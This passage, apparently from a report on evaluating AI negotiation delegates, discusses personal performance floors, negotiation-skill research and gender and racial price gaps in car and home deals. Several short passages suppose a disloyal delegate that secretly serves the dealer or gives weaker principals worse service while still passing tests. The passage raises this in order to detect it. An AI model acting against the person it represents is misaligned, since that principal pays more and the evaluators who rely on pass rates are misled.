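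Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a temporary ban in March 2026, but a federal appeals court overturned the ban in August. The court let its decision stand in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and set no general rule for AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*.

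In an interview in Kern's *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (2026), CarEdge's chief executive, Zach Shefska, said the law should not force every business to negotiate with every AI agent. But he thinks a car dealer who would give a person a written price needs a strong reason to withhold it from that person's agent. He also expects dealers to welcome agents, which could spare their sales staff hours of preliminary questions. Shefska sells an AI agent service, so he has an interest in this forecast. Still, if agents are cheaper to serve, some dealers could offer them better terms than they offer people.

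Refusals can matter as much as worse terms. Suppose one seller in five refuses to deal with Ana's delegate, and the others leave it with a surplus of $656. If a refusal means no car, the average surplus is

0.8 × 656 = 525,

which is $75 below the floor. If Ana steps in after each refusal and bargains as well as usual, it is

0.8 × 656 + 0.2 × 600 = 645,

and the delegate passes by $45. An evaluator who drops the refusals would report $656 in both cases.

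### Testing the delegate as sellers will meet it

If a delegate will identify itself as an AI in ordinary use, it should do so in the trial at the same point and in the same words, including anything it says about the person it represents. If principals will take over after a refusal, the trial should let them do so. If the delegate won't identify itself, the evaluator can ask counterparts afterwards what they thought they were dealing with, since some will have guessed it was an AI.

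If the trial also includes sellers who aren't told, the evaluator can see why a disclosed delegate passes or fails. With Ana's figures, the effect of sending a disclosed delegate splits into two parts:

656 − 600 = (800 − 600) + (656 − 800) = 200 − 144 = 56.

The delegate's bargaining adds $200 and the seller's reaction takes away $144, leaving $56. A developer could use this breakdown to decide whether to work on the delegate's bargaining or on how it introduces itself. Ana's delegate will identify itself, so only the $56 counts towards the floor.

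## Differences in negotiating skill and a floor for each person

Ana gains $56 by sending a disclosed delegate because she would have won only $600 alone. A buyer who would have won $900 from the same seller would lose $244 by sending the same delegate. To judge the delegate for a particular person, an evaluator has to know how much people differ in bargaining skill and whether someone who bargains well once will do so again.

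### How much of a result comes from the person

A negotiator's share of the bargaining range depends on several things at once:

share = population average + own skill + counterpart's weakness + fit between the two + luck

One negotiation isn't enough to separate these terms. If Ana gets a good price, she may be a good negotiator, the seller may be a weak one, or the two may have got on well. Researchers separate the terms by having each person bargain with several partners. If Ana does well against all of hers, she is probably skilled, and if everyone does well against the seller, the seller is probably weak.

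In *Are some negotiators better than others?* (2008), Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues had people negotiate with several partners in turn, in an exercise that mixed shared and opposing interests. Individual differences explained 46% of the variation in economic results and 19% in how people felt about the negotiation. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft used a similar design with groups of four and found that negotiators' behaviour was largely consistent across partners.

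Rotating partners can't separate the fit between two negotiators from luck, because the same two people can only meet for the first time once. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, got round this by using twins as stand-ins for each other. They recruited 124 pairs at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, and sent the twins in each pair to separate tents to haggle over fictional used furniture. While one twin bargained with a seller in the first tent, the other bargained with that seller's twin in the second. Cash prizes ranged from $1 to $20 depending on the result, and 5% of the negotiations ended without a deal, according to *Twin peeks* (2018), a news article from Washington University in St. Louis.

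Twins tended to do about equally well, which suggests that negotiating skill is stable. But they also tended to struggle against the same opponents, and this fit between particular negotiators explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. For people's feelings about the negotiation, individual differences explained more than twice as much as fit. Twins are imperfect copies of each other, so the method probably understates both effects.

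If fit also varies between kinds of seller, Ana may need more than one floor. She could do well against private sellers and badly against dealers, and her average over both would then be too low a floor for private sellers and too high a floor for dealers.

### Intelligence and personality are weak guides

*On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013) combined the results of many studies and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and four of the five main personality traits, all but conscientiousness, each predicted at least one negotiation outcome. Researchers had long believed that such traits hardly mattered in negotiation. The effects were stronger in field data than in laboratory studies.

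However, the outcomes included the two sides' joint gain and the counterpart's satisfaction, which a trait can predict even if it doesn't win the person any more money. According to Harvard's Program on Negotiation in *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, highly intelligent negotiators in the 2008 rotation study created more value than others but claimed slightly less of it for themselves, so intelligence made no significant difference to how well they did.

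Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017) found something similar in *Sense and sensibility*. They had 130 people, mostly students in Switzerland, negotiate an eight-part job contract in pairs, with extra pay for a better result. Neither intelligence test scores nor any of the five personality traits were related to the results. People who were good at recognising emotions reached deals with a larger joint gain, but it was their counterparts who earned more. The study was too small to detect weak effects reliably.

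Elfenbein (2021) argues in *Individual differences in negotiation* that any account of individual differences has to include both parties. A trait that helps Ana against one seller may not help her against the next, so her personality scores alone will predict her results poorly even if her skill is real.

### Information, patience and dislike of haggling

Skill is only one reason some buyers regularly pay more than others. Some don't know what the dealer paid for the car, some need a car today, and some will pay more to end an unpleasant conversation.

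New cars are a good place to study these differences, because many people negotiate over nearly identical goods. *How the Internet Lowers Prices* (Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso, 2005) matched about 1,500 purchases in California with a survey of the buyers. It adjusted for the exact model and trim, options, the dealer's trade-in offer and the number of competing dealers nearby. It also adjusted for sales in the last five days of the month, when a buyer may get a low price without any skill because salespeople trying to meet a quota have less reason to hold out for a high one.

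Online information and a referral from an online buying service together lowered the price by 1.5%, or about $345 on a $23,000 car. That was 22% of the dealer's average gross profit on a vehicle. The most valuable information seemed to be the invoice price, what the dealer had paid. A buyer who overpays because she doesn't know the invoice price may still be a good negotiator.

Zettelmeyer and colleagues also mention their earlier finding that the poorest and least educated buyers pay the most for the same car. This could reflect less information, fewer alternatives or the way dealers treat them, as well as weaker bargaining. The same team's *What matters in a price negotiation* (2011) uses the California data to test how private information, patience and dislike of bargaining affect the split between buyer and dealer.

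Online haggling sometimes leaves little room for skill. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, a study of more than 25 million eBay listings by Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis, found that a third of the bargaining interactions ended in immediate agreement. Most of the rest ended in a delayed agreement or none. Bargaining power also mattered. For example, a seller with three interested buyers can get a high price without being good at haggling.

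All these influences belong in the unaided result. An evaluator needs to separate them only because some last longer than others. A dislike of haggling may last for years, while a buyer who doesn't know the invoice price can look it up online. Suppose Ana paid too much last time because her old car had just broken down. An evaluator who mistakes her hurry for lack of skill will set her floor too low for a purchase she doesn't have to rush.

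### Why one floor for everyone fails

Suppose that people bargaining alone win an average share of 0.45. One delegate wins 0.50 no matter who sends it, and another wins 0.40.

| Principal | Share won alone | Change with the 0.50 delegate | Change with the 0.40 delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak negotiator | 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Average negotiator | 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Strong negotiator | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

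An evaluator who checks only whether a delegate beats 0.45 will pass the 0.50 delegate and fail the 0.40 delegate. But on a $2,000 bargaining range like Ana's, the strong negotiator would get $200 less with the 0.50 delegate than alone, while the weak negotiator would get $200 more with the 0.40 delegate.

These mistakes would affect about 62% of people if individual averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 31% average more than 0.50 alone and would do better without the delegate that passed. Another 31% average less than 0.40 and would gain from the delegate that failed.

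### Three ways to estimate a personal floor

The most direct evidence is how the person did in past negotiations. Computing a surplus share from an old deal requires the seller's reservation price, which the buyer rarely learns. An evaluator can instead compare the price the person paid with what others paid for the same thing, with adjustments like those Zettelmeyer and colleagues made for cars. Failed negotiations have to count too, as they do in a trial.

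Past results are a better guide for a company's purchasing staff, who may have hundreds of deals on file, than for a person who buys a car every eight years. They also go out of date, because once Ana starts sending a delegate to every negotiation, she stops adding to her record of negotiating alone.

If someone has no negotiating record, the evaluator can estimate what they would have won alone from the results of similar people in the unaided arm of a randomized trial. Useful predictors might include experience, dislike of haggling and how much research the buyer has done. Gender and race may also predict prices, but using them would hold delegates to a lower standard when they represent people to whom sellers already offer worse terms.

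A short test negotiation is the third option. Organisers of student negotiation competitions already use role-play to compare skill, as *In Search of Master Negotiators* (2023) describes. The designer of a test sets both reservation prices and can therefore calculate the share exactly. The test need not take long, since Schlegel and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for an entire job contract. They also made pay depend on the result, and noted that without this incentive people may value the points very differently.

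It is less clear whether a test predicts real bargaining. Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer (2022) warn in *Embracing Complexity*, a review of negotiation research, that the field relies heavily on simplified simulations among strangers, and that tactics that succeed in one situation often fail in another. Someone who bargains hard over imaginary furniture may give in quickly when a real seller looks hurt. The delegate's maker also shouldn't run the test, because a test that people do badly on would set floors that are easy for the delegate to beat.

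### Combining Ana's record with the population average

Suppose Ana has bought four cars without help and won an average share of 0.60. A floor of 0.60 would probably be too high, because people with unusually good records have usually had some good luck. A floor of 0.45, the population average, would ignore her record. A sensible estimate lies in between. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for moving individual records towards the average in this way.

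How far to pull depends on two variances, which measure spread. Suppose that people's long-run averages have a variance of 0.01, and that one person's results vary from deal to deal with a variance of 0.04. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, so a person's own results vary more than people do. The weight on Ana's record is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04 ÷ 4) = 0.5,

where the 4 is her number of past deals. Her floor is then

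0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.525.

A delegate expected to win 0.50 passes the population floor of 0.45 but fails hers. By using it, she would expect to lose 0.025 per deal, or $50 on a $2,000 range. If the record had been shorter but of the same quality, the delegate would have passed.

| Past deals, averaging 0.60 | Weight on her record | Ana's floor | Delegate expected to win 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
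| None | 0 | 0.45 | Passes |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 | Passes |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.525 | Fails |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.57 | Fails |

The floor is an estimate of what Ana would win on average, and single deals can fall far from it. In the car purchase she would have paid $11,400, a share of only 0.30. Her results vary so much that a deal this bad is not unusual for her. A delegate can therefore beat her result in one deal and still be a poor choice for her in general.

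The floor is also uncertain. With four deals on record, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.07, so Ana's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.66. There is about a 64% chance it is above 0.50. An evaluator who tells her not to use the delegate would be wrong more than a third of the time, although that is still the better advice if she cares only about results.

Knowing more about similar people changes the starting point. Suppose buyers with Ana's experience average 0.50 when negotiating alone, and the variance among them is 0.006. Her own record then gets a weight of 0.375, and her floor rises slightly to 0.5375.

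A similar calculation shows how much a test negotiation can contribute. Suppose Ana takes several tests instead of supplying past deals, and her skill in tests differs from her skill with real sellers by an amount that varies between people with a variance of 0.01. The weight on her test results is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 ÷ number of tests),

which can never exceed 0.5, however many tests she takes. More testing reduces luck, but it can't make the test more like a real negotiation.

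All of these floors depend on the assumed variances, which an evaluator would have to estimate from many people with several deals each. Here, stable differences between people make up a fifth of the total variation. If they made up 46%, the share that the 2008 rotation study attributed to individual differences, Ana's record of four deals would get a weight of about 0.77 and her floor would be about 0.57. A controlled exercise keeps the goods and payoffs the same for everyone, unlike real car purchases, so the share among real car buyers may be closer to a fifth, but that is a guess.

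### How well people know their own skill

Ana has had little chance to find out how well she negotiates, so what she tells the evaluator about her skill may be wrong. A buyer who talks a seller down from $11,800 to $11,400 may feel triumphant, but she can't tell whether the result was good without knowing that the seller would have accepted $10,000, and she will probably never learn that.

Self-assessments do have some value, though. In the 2008 rotation study, people with more positive beliefs about negotiation tended to do better. Schlegel and colleagues found that people who recognised emotions well rated themselves as more cooperative, and their counterparts agreed. Those counterparts also made higher gains. People may therefore know their bargaining style better than they know how it affects what they win.

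An evaluator can ask everyone in a trial to rate their own negotiating skill before random assignment, then check how well the ratings predict results among those who negotiate without a delegate. If the ratings predict results well, they can help set floors for people with no negotiating record. If they don't, a person's confidence is a poor reason to send a delegate or to decline one.

### Do weak negotiators gain more?

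No experiment with AI delegates seems to have reported gains separately for weak and strong negotiators. Zhu and colleagues gave every participant access to AI help in every game, so they had no unaided scores to sort the players by.

The closest evidence is older and comes from car sales. Zettelmeyer and colleagues compared buyers who strongly disliked bargaining with buyers who liked it.

| Help | Saving for buyers who dislike bargaining | Saving for buyers who like it |
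|---|---|---|
| Information on the car they bought | 1.5% | None |
| Referral from an online buying service | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Information helped only the reluctant bargainers. The referral helped both groups equally, probably because the bargaining power came from the service, which could send customers to a competing dealer. People who dislike haggling aren't necessarily bad at it, and buyers weren't randomly assigned to use the Internet. The researchers adjusted for buyers' attitudes and knowledge but acknowledge that this can't fully rule out selection. Of the buyers who had used the Internet, 78% told the dealer so, and part of the saving may have come from the dealer's reaction.

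A delegate could add the same amount to what each person would have won alone, as the referral did, and it would then pass for everyone or for no one. If it instead bargains equally well for everyone, a principal who would have won more alone gains exactly that much less. A real delegate may fall between these extremes, because strong negotiators may give it better instructions. Suppose the share it wins is 0.32 plus 0.4 times the share the principal would have won alone.

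| Share won alone | Share with the delegate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.44 | +0.14 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 0.525 (Ana's floor) | 0.53 | +0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.04 |

This delegate also wins 0.50 for the average principal, but it barely passes the test for Ana. An evaluator therefore needs to know how well Ana does alone and how well the delegate does for people like her.

Comparing people's results before and after they get a delegate would be misleading. With the variances used for Ana, someone who won 0.25 in a single past deal can expect about 0.41 in the next one, because much of the poor result was bad luck. Someone who won 0.65 can expect about 0.49. Even a delegate that changed nothing would therefore appear to raise the first person's share by 0.16 and lower the second's by the same amount. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes almost any form of help seem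 most helpful to weak negotiators.

A randomized trial avoids the problem if the evaluator measures skill before randomly assigning people to the two arms, then compares the arms among people with similar scores. But it needs a large sample. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between the gains of the weaker and stronger halves takes about four times as many people as detecting an average gain of 0.05.

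A disloyal delegate can also clear a low personal floor easily. The dealer's delegate, for example, could charge Ana $11,800 and still pass. Suppose a delegate wins 0.62 for a principal who would have won 0.60 alone, and 0.35 for one who would have won 0.30. It passes for both, though it may have worked much harder for the first. An evaluator can check by sending the delegate to similar sellers for both principals, with the same instructions and reservation price and whatever else it normally knows about each of them. If it still wins much less for the weaker negotiator, it is giving that person worse service, which neither floor would have revealed.

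## Gender and racial gaps in what people win unaided

A personal floor can be low even when the person bargains well. If a dealer quotes a Black buyer more than an equally skilled white buyer, the Black buyer will probably pay more when bargaining alone, and a delegate will have a lower floor to beat. How much this matters depends on the size and cause of such gaps.

Most of the research concerns gender. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Mazei and colleagues found that men won more than women on average, but that the gap was smaller when negotiators had experience, knew the bargaining range or represented somebody else. Research on the gap has mostly used hypothetical negotiations held face to face (Greenberg and Petrie, 2025, *Communication architecture affects gender differences in negotiation*), so the gap could be different in real purchases.

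### Paying more for the same home

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Shue (2023), in *The Gender Gap in Housing Returns*, studied American home sales between 1991 and 2017. Single women earned 1.5 percentage points less a year on their homes than single men. When and where they bought and sold explained 45% of this gap. Most of the rest arose because women paid about 2% more than men for the same home and sold it for about 2% less. On a $300,000 home, that would cost a woman roughly $6,000 when she bought and another $6,000 when she sold.

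Women listed their homes for less and also did worse in the haggling between the list price and the final price. Prices were highest when a man sold to a woman and lowest when a woman sold to a man. The gap shrank in tight markets, where several buyers bid for each home and there is less haggling. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Shue take this as a sign that negotiation matters. If women paid more only because they valued the homes more, they would also outbid men in tight markets, and the gap would remain there.

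In Denmark, however, Andersen, Marx and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Gender Differences in Negotiation* that single men and women got different prices because they had bought different homes, not because they bargained differently. They started with 337,685 sales between 1994 and 2013 and at first found the same pattern as in the United States. The gap narrowed when they accounted for each property's tax valuation and disappeared when they compared repeat sales of the same property. Men and women selling a home inherited from a parent also got equally good prices. These sellers had not chosen the home, so differences in men's and women's taste in property could not affect the comparison.

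This doesn't overturn the American result, because Goldsmith-Pinkham and Shue also compared repeat sales and still found a gap. But they had less information about the people involved and had to infer gender from names. Homes also change between sales, although the American gap remained large among homes whose listings mentioned no renovation. Perhaps the gap differs between countries. Shan, Keller and Joseph (2021) examined that question in *Are men better negotiators everywhere*, a newer meta-analysis of gender and culture.

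### Bargaining with and without knowing the other person's gender

Greenberg and Petrie avoided the problem that homes differ by having 462 American students haggle over an imaginary good. In each round, the computer gave the buyer a value between $45 and $55 and the seller a cost between $10 and $20, and each knew only their own figure. They had five minutes to agree on a price, and the surplus began to shrink after three. Everyone bargained with four partners and was paid their earnings from one round.

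Some students bargained by video, by ordinary voice call, or by typing messages beside a photo of their partner. The women in these groups earned an average of $16.78 and the men $17.88, a gap of 6.2%. The gap was 10% when a man and a woman bargained with each other. Among students who used anonymous chat or voice-changing software, men and women earned the same.

The evidence that hiding gender closes the gap is weaker than the evidence that a gap exists when gender is known. The difference between the two sets of conditions has a p-value of about 0.10, or 0.15 after correction for multiple tests. Hiding gender also didn't raise women's average earnings, which hardly changed, while men's fell by about $1. This was partly because typing was slow and delays cost both sides money.

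In *Closing the Gender Gap in Multilateral Negotiations Through Institutional Changes*, Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues (2023) had groups of two men and one woman play a bargaining game much like the one Godazgar and colleagues used to test AI labels. When silhouettes showed the players' gender, men earned 16% more than women. Women included in a deal got shares as large as men's, but women were left out more often. Without the silhouettes, the gap was 1.1%.

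Knowing a partner's gender can also hurt men. Huang and Low (2018), in *The Myth of the Male Negotiator*, had 232 students in Pennsylvania split $20 in pairs. Each partner chose either $15 or $5, and both got nothing if they chose the same amount. Without communication, men who knew their partner's gender earned more than women, because they played tougher against women than against men. When the pairs could chat first, the men lost this advantage. They issued ultimatums to other men more than twice as often as to women, and pairs of men earned $15.60 together, compared with over $18 for other pairs. Men and women who didn't know each other's gender did about equally well, with or without chat.

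Townsend, Kray and Delecourt (2026), in *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical*, found no significant difference between women's and men's economic results in two settings. In one, 231 MBA students did face-to-face exercises every week of a negotiation course. In the other, 846 people bargained over imaginary camping supplies in anonymous online chats. Partners rated women higher than men on trust and fairness in the course and liked them more in the chats.

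### Why the findings on gender conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count failed negotiations. Alamaa and Säve-Söderbergh (2025), in *Do Women Ask for Less and Give-In More Than Men Do*, had 768 participants in Bologna bargain as workers and employers over the pay for a real 20-minute job. Women asked for less than men and conceded more when the employer made a counteroffer. They earned less per deal but closed more deals, and their expected earnings were the same as men's. Counting only completed deals would therefore show a gap that disappears when failures are counted as zero, as the floor requires.

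The amount of money at stake doesn't explain much of the gap by itself. The gap is clear in American house prices and absent in classroom exercises, as you'd expect if stakes mattered, but the students in Greenberg and Petrie's study showed a gap when each pair had only about $35 to divide.

Ambiguity about whether to negotiate may matter more. Townsend and colleagues note that everyone in their studies knew they were supposed to negotiate, and that earlier research found women do worse when this is unclear. A job candidate often can't tell whether an offer is negotiable, and people who decline to negotiate would not appear in a study of bargaining. The MBA students were also learning to negotiate, and experience was one of the factors that narrowed the gap in Mazei and colleagues' meta-analysis.

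Another possible explanation is that women are less willing to make the first move. Gangadharan, Gertsberg and colleagues (2024) found that women were more reluctant than men to move first in a game that favoured whoever did. But women in Greenberg and Petrie's study made the first offer as often as men, at similar prices, and still earned less when their partners knew their gender. When Baranski and colleagues required every player to begin with an offer, the gap did not close and may have widened, from 16% to 27%.

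Differences in anonymity fit the results best, though not perfectly. In all of these experiments where people didn't know each other's gender, men and women had similar earnings or expected earnings. When they did know, the results ranged from a clear advantage for men to none. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that women have lower floors. The gap depends on the market, so an estimate from anonymous chat may be wrong for a car showroom.

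### Higher quotes for Black buyers

The best-known evidence on race comes from car dealerships. Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, sent pairs of testers to Chicago-area dealers more than 300 times. All the testers followed the same bargaining script, so differences in what they asked for or how they bargained should not have affected the results. Dealers still offered white men significantly lower prices. Their offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher, and their offers to Black women were about $410 higher.

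*Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres, 1995) reports that in an earlier test in the same city, dealers asked white women for a markup 40% higher than white men's, Black men for more than double the white men's markup, and Black women for more than triple. Black women faced the worst terms in this test, whereas Black men did in the later one. Both tests are good evidence of unequal treatment, but neither gives a figure that an evaluator could safely apply to a particular buyer.

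The testers' results also differ from those of real buyers. Using a national survey of consumer spending, Goldberg found in 1996 that white and minority buyers paid similar average prices for new cars. Real buyers can research prices, avoid certain dealers and walk away when they like, whereas the testers had to follow a script. The audits therefore measure how dealers treat people who behave identically. The floor depends on what people pay after they have adapted, which is what the survey measures.

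Black car buyers may also pay more for financing. Dealers who arrange a car loan can often raise the interest rate and receive extra money from the lender. Lanning, in *Testing Models of Economic Discrimination Using the Discretionary Markup*, found that this practice produces an average disparity between Black and white customers. A delegate that negotiates only the price of the car would leave that disparity in place. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and Shue, Bayer and colleagues found in 2017 that Black and Hispanic homebuyers in four American cities paid a 3% premium.

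Employers can penalise people for bargaining. In a 2019 study of salary negotiations, Hernandez and colleagues found that evaluators expected Black candidates to negotiate less than white ones. Black candidates who negotiated more than expected got lower salaries, especially from more prejudiced evaluators. Telling a Black candidate to ask for more could therefore lower their salary.

### What a delegate could remove

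These gaps have three sources: what people ask for, how they bargain and how counterparts treat them.

| Source | Example | What a delegate could do |
|---|---|---|
| What people ask for | Women in Bologna asked for lower salaries | Remove the gap by choosing the target itself |
| How they bargain | Women in Bologna gave way more | Remove the gap by making the same concessions for everyone |
| How counterparts treat them | Chicago dealers quoted Black testers more for the same script | Remove the gap only if counterparts can't tell whom it represents |

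The first of these remedies fails if the delegate copies its principal's target. If a woman tells it to ask for $80,000 when a similar man would say $90,000, the delegate's target reproduces the gap. *He, She, “They” at the Bargaining Table… Woman, Man or Just Negotiators*, a research review, reports that lower targets are common among women.

When students in Greenberg and Petrie's study told their partners what the good was worth to them or cost them, women were 17 percentage points more likely than men to tell the truth, and men's lies were about twice as large. A delegate could close this difference in honesty by bluffing for everyone or for no one. But the difference was about as large when students couldn't tell each other's gender, so it can't by itself explain why the gap in earnings appeared only when they could.

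Unequal treatment is the hardest cause of these gaps to remove. A delegate could haggle without naming its principal, but a dealer will usually learn the name before the sale is final and could then raise the loan rate. How much a delegate helps also depends on the dealer's motives. Ayres and Siegelman found some signs that dealers used race and gender to guess how much a customer would pay, though their data didn't strongly support any one theory. A delegate with a rival quote might correct a bad guess, but it would do little if the dealer were acting out of dislike.

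The sources of these gaps also affect each other. A woman may set a low target partly because people have punished her for asking for more. Recalde and Vesterlund, in *Gender Differences in Negotiation and Policy for Improvement*, conclude that encouraging women to negotiate more or differently often backfires, and that changing institutions tends to work better. Whether AI delegates narrow these gaps is a separate empirical question.

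### When discrimination lowers the floor

Suppose Mark and Denise each want a car like Ana's and would each pay up to $12,000. They are equally skilled, ask for the same price and use the same arguments. If they negotiated alone, Mark would pay $11,200, and dealers would charge Denise, who is Black, $11,600. The same delegate gets each of them a car for $11,500.

| | Mark | Denise |
|---|---|---|
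| Price alone | $11,200 | $11,600 |
| Price with the delegate | $11,500 | $11,500 |
| Result | Fails by $300 | Passes by $100 |

The delegate did equally well for both, and only the dealers' treatment of Denise turned a failure into a pass.

The floor also allows a delegate to preserve the gap. If the delegate paid $11,150 for Mark and $11,550 for Denise, it would beat each person's unaided price by $50, but Denise would still pay $400 more than Mark. The delegate would also pass a test of averages, because its average price of $11,350 is below the unaided average of $11,400.

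Leaving race out of the estimate doesn't solve the problem. If Denise has bought four cars, the prices she paid already include any extra that dealers charged because of her race. Shrinking her estimate towards the population average would offset only part of this, and with enough purchases on record, her floor would include almost all of that extra.

A delegate secretly working for the dealer could also charge Denise $400 more than Mark and still pass for both.

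### Two ways to repair the floor

One repair is to leave discriminatory treatment out of the floor. The evaluator asks what Denise would have paid if dealers had treated her as they treat Mark. Paired tests like Ayres and Siegelman's could supply the estimate. If dealers charge Black testers $400 more for the same script, Denise's floor becomes

11,600 − 400 = 11,200,

and the delegate fails for her by $300, as it does for Mark.

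This repair corrects only for the dealers' behaviour and leaves the effect of the principal's own bargaining in the floor. Suppose Claire would also pay $11,600 alone, but only $150 of the difference between her price and Mark's comes from how dealers treat women, and the other $250 comes from her conceding sooner. Her repaired floor is $11,450, and the delegate misses it by $50. The repair therefore needs an estimate of how much each source contributes, which is difficult to make when people concede sooner because they expect worse treatment.

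The evaluator also has to decide what price equal treatment would produce. If dealers couldn't tell who was Black, they might offer everyone Mark's price, or they might settle on $11,400 for both. The second outcome is plausible because, in Greenberg and Petrie's results, hiding gender equalised earnings mainly by lowering men's. If the standard were $11,400, the delegate would fail for Denise by $100 instead of $300. If the same standard applied to Mark, a delegate could cost him $200 and still pass.

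The other fix is to set one standard for equally skilled people. The evaluator could measure skill in test negotiations where nobody knows anyone's race or gender, group people with similar scores, and hold the delegate to the same price for everyone in a group. The evaluator then doesn't have to estimate how much discrimination each person faces, but still has to choose the price. For Mark and Denise, the group average would again be $11,400. Using the price of the best-treated members, $11,200, protects them both. But the lowest price in a group might be due to luck, so it would be safer to use the average price of those who don't face discrimination.

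A shared bar also depends on what counts as skill. If the test rewards bluffing, honest people will score lower and their delegates will be held to a lower bar, which may suit a delegate that bluffs but not one that follows their wishes.

### The alternative Denise actually has

A defender of the ordinary floor can object to both repairs that Denise cannot buy from a dealer who treats her like Mark. She pays $11,600 without the delegate and $11,500 with it, so an evaluator who kept it off the market for missing the $11,200 bar would leave her $100 worse off. The counterfactual account of harm supports the ordinary floor too, since the closest world without the delegate still contains the same dealers.

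The defender can add that the delegate didn't cause the extra $400. Richens and colleagues' example of the doctor and the passing stranger suggests that the right comparison depends on who owes what to whom. Dealers owe Denise equal treatment, but it is less clear that a software company owes her compensation when they fail to provide it.

This reply gives Denise a strong reason to use the delegate, but it is weaker as a defense of the delegate's quality. The company owes her the same quality of service as it owes Mark, especially if they pay the same fee, and dealers' prejudice is no reason to expect less from its software. A company that advertised its pass rate would also benefit from prejudice, because its delegate would pass more often the worse dealers treated its customers.

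An evaluator can therefore use the ordinary floor to advise Denise and the repaired floor to grade the delegate, so that she can still use a delegate that fails the grade but gets her a better deal than she has now. The report would show that the delegate gains her $100 over her own alternative, which is a reason to use it today. It would also show that her deal falls $300 short of equal treatment, which is a reason to keep looking for a better delegate and perhaps to complain about the dealer.

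## Whether AI delegates close or reproduce gender and racial gaps

Denise would pay $400 more than Mark if each negotiated alone. The delegate that pays $11,500 for each of them removes this gap because the example assumes it treats them identically. Real delegates take instructions from people who differ, and sellers may find out whom they represent. A gap can therefore persist under delegation, and in one experiment some gender differences reversed.

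### Writing instructions for a car deal

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each deal had $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for buying and another for selling. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Their agents then bargained with other participants' agents, and a failed negotiation counted as zero.

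Participants received a bonus of 0.1% of the surplus their agents won, averaged across the buyer and seller roles. Everyone had the same goal and the same facts about the car, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. Other people bargained over the same car themselves in real time, each as either buyer or seller.

Results varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though one AI model did all the negotiating for the agents' side of the comparison. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the study by a company that sells simulated shoppers, gives one reason. Equal splits of the surplus, which protect weak bargainers, made up about 35% of the deals between people and roughly 14% of the deals between agents.

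The participants' measured characteristics, such as gender and personality, together explained about 16.9% of the variation in results, while the text of their instructions, converted into numbers, explained 63%. Much of the difference in how well people's agents did was therefore explained by the instructions but could not be predicted from the writers' measured characteristics.

A characteristic that explains little of the variation can still go with a sizeable gap. Suppose that gender alone explained 1% of it, that half the participants were women, and that surpluses had a standard deviation of $1,000. The gap between men and women would be

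2 × √0.01 × 1,000 = 200,

or $200 a car.

Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own goal. This ability varies from person to person and doesn't necessarily come with skill at haggling. Ana's personal floor depends on how well she bargains, while her delegate's result depends partly on how well she writes instructions. If she bargains well but writes poor instructions, she is especially likely to lose by delegating.

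*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports in its abstract that the gender and personality of the people who wrote the agents' instructions helped to predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions. According to eLLMo, which uses the study to promote its own product, women did worse than men as sellers when they bargained for themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's. eLLMo gives no dollar figure for either gap. The reversal is a good reason to check a new delegate for gender differences, but not enough evidence to predict their size.

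Some of the change may come from preparation, because people who wrote instructions could practise before the real negotiation. Both sides also switched to agents at once, so the study can't show what a woman would gain by sending an agent to bargain with a human buyer. Imas and colleagues name negotiations between agents and people as their next step.

An AI delegate can reproduce a gender or racial gap in four ways: through the principal's instructions, the model's assumptions about the principal, the counterpart's knowledge of the principal, and differences in the quality of the model each person can get.

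### What principals ask for

People put their beliefs about bargaining into their instructions, and those beliefs can be wrong. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which entrants wrote prompts for AI agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan, but warm agents tended to do better overall than cold or ruthless ones, although dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share. If women ask for a warm style more often than men do, their agents could do better than men's. This is only a guess, though it would fit the reversal among sellers.

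Instructions could also help people who give in under pressure. Vaccaro and Curhan point out that an AI agent can stay warm towards a hostile counterpart, or firm against emotional appeals. A buyer who knows she concedes too early can set her limits beforehand, and the delegate will keep to them during the negotiation.

The results of Project Deal, the marketplace for Anthropic's employees, suggest that style matters less than this. Participants who asked for aggressive tactics got higher opening prices when selling. But Anthropic found no significant difference in how often their goods sold, or in the final price after adjusting for the opening price. The adjustment makes the second result hard to interpret, because a high opening price is one of the main ways an aggressive seller could get more. The marketplace was also small, with 69 employees who each had a $100 budget.

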